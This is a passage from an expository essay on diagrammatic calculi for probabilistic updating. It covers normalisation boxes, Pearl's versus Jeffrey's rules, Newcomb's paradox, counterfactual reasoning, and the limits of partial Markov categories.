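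The difference between observing and intervening is also central to Newcomb's paradox, which Di Lavore and Román draw as a diagram. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains 1 coin. An accurate predictor has put 1,000 coins in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Their diagram compares the prediction with the action. If we observe that the agent takes only the closed box, the payoff is 1,000 coins, and if we observe that the agent takes both, it is 1 coin. If we intervene on the action instead, the prediction keeps its earlier probability, and taking both boxes always yields 1 coin more than taking only the closed one.

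### Normalisation boxes

Jacobs and colleagues keep composition associative and draw a shaded box around any part of a diagram that they want to normalise. Their rules include these:

- A channel that follows the evidence can move out of the box if it can't fail, because it doesn't change the total.
- Two unconnected diagrams in one box can have separate boxes.
- A box around a diagram that is already normalised has no effect.

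The main addition is a rule for removing boxes. Suppose a box contains a diagram that draws a value from ω, observes that it equals the input x and returns it. If ω gives every value a non-zero probability, we can replace the box with a plain wire, since the result is always x. If ω gives x probability 0, the observation fails, so the rule doesn't apply. In the smoking example, if every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, we couldn't learn from the data how often smokers without tar get cancer.

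We can remove a box inside another one if the inner box only divides by a constant. Jacobs and colleagues show this with Alice and Bob, who want to meet but can't communicate. Suppose both consider the café 60% likely and the park 40%. Alice imagines where Bob would go and conditions on choosing the same place, which raises the café to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), about 69%. Bob imagines Alice reasoning this way and reaches 77%. Each round adds another box, but the inner ones are redundant, so we can multiply the original probabilities together and normalise once. With more rounds, the probability of the café approaches 1.

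For Jeffrey's rule, the inner box has to stay because it divides by a different number for each outcome.

The same rules cover counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment. Jacobs and colleagues draw the situation twice, once as it happened and once with the treatment imposed. The two copies share their unknown background factors. Conditioning the first copy on what happened changes the probabilities of these factors, and so the answer in the second. In their example, 25% of all patients would survive if everyone received the treatment, but only 1/46, about 2%, of those who died untreated would have survived with it.

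Boxes and brackets mostly lead to the same derivations. I think boxes suit a calculus of updating better, because the total outside the box remains available. This total is the validity of the evidence, which the product rule needs. When every process is already normalised, an observation on its own can only succeed with probability 1 or fail.

### Inequalities, groups and numbers

The rules of derivation in these systems are equations. *Partial Markov Categories* mentions that Pearl's rule increases validity and Jeffrey's rule reduces divergence, but takes both facts from earlier work on finite distributions. Deriving the first fact in the calculus would require an order on diagrams, which Di Lavore, Román, Sobociński and Széles study in a separate 2025 paper. Deriving the second would also require logarithms, but the diagrams can express only addition, multiplication and normalisation of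 probabilities.

In the diagrams, the evidence for Jeffrey's rule is a distribution, which doesn't record how many tests there were. Jacobs and Stein instead use a multiset, which records how often each result occurs but not the order. *Partial Markov Categories* leaves the multiset version to further work and says that Jeffrey's update "remains more mysterious" than Pearl's.

We can still derive individual cases with boxes. For three people with two positive results and one negative, we draw three copies of the test side by side and observe the results. The copies are unconnected, so each gets its own box, which gives probabilities of 9/85, 9/85 and 1/115. Picking one person at random is a channel that can't fail, so it can stay outside the boxes, and the result is Jeffrey's 7.3%. However, each list of results needs a separate derivation. The general theorem about groups of any size would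 need wires that carry multisets.

The general rules also contain no particular probabilities. The laws of partial Markov categories hold for relations too, where Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules agree on evidence that was possible beforehand, so these laws alone cannot prove that the two rules differ on such evidence. Showing the difference requires a numerical example like the unclear test, calculated outside the calculus. None of the three systems, with conditionals, brackets or boxes, comes with a proof that its normalisation rules are complete for finite distributions. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* also leaves open whether its rules can derive every causal effect that the observations determine.

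Continuous quantities also cause difficulties, because comparing them with exact values again leaves nothing to normalise and one of the laws behind the removal rule for boxes fails. *Partial Markov Categories* therefore contains a second construction, which allows observations of definite values but not comparisons between two random values. Any diagram with such observations reduces to an observation and an ordinary channel, and this channel is the normalised result. Bayes' theorem still holds. Observing the same value twice isn't automatically equivalent to observing it once, but one can add this equivalence as an axiom.
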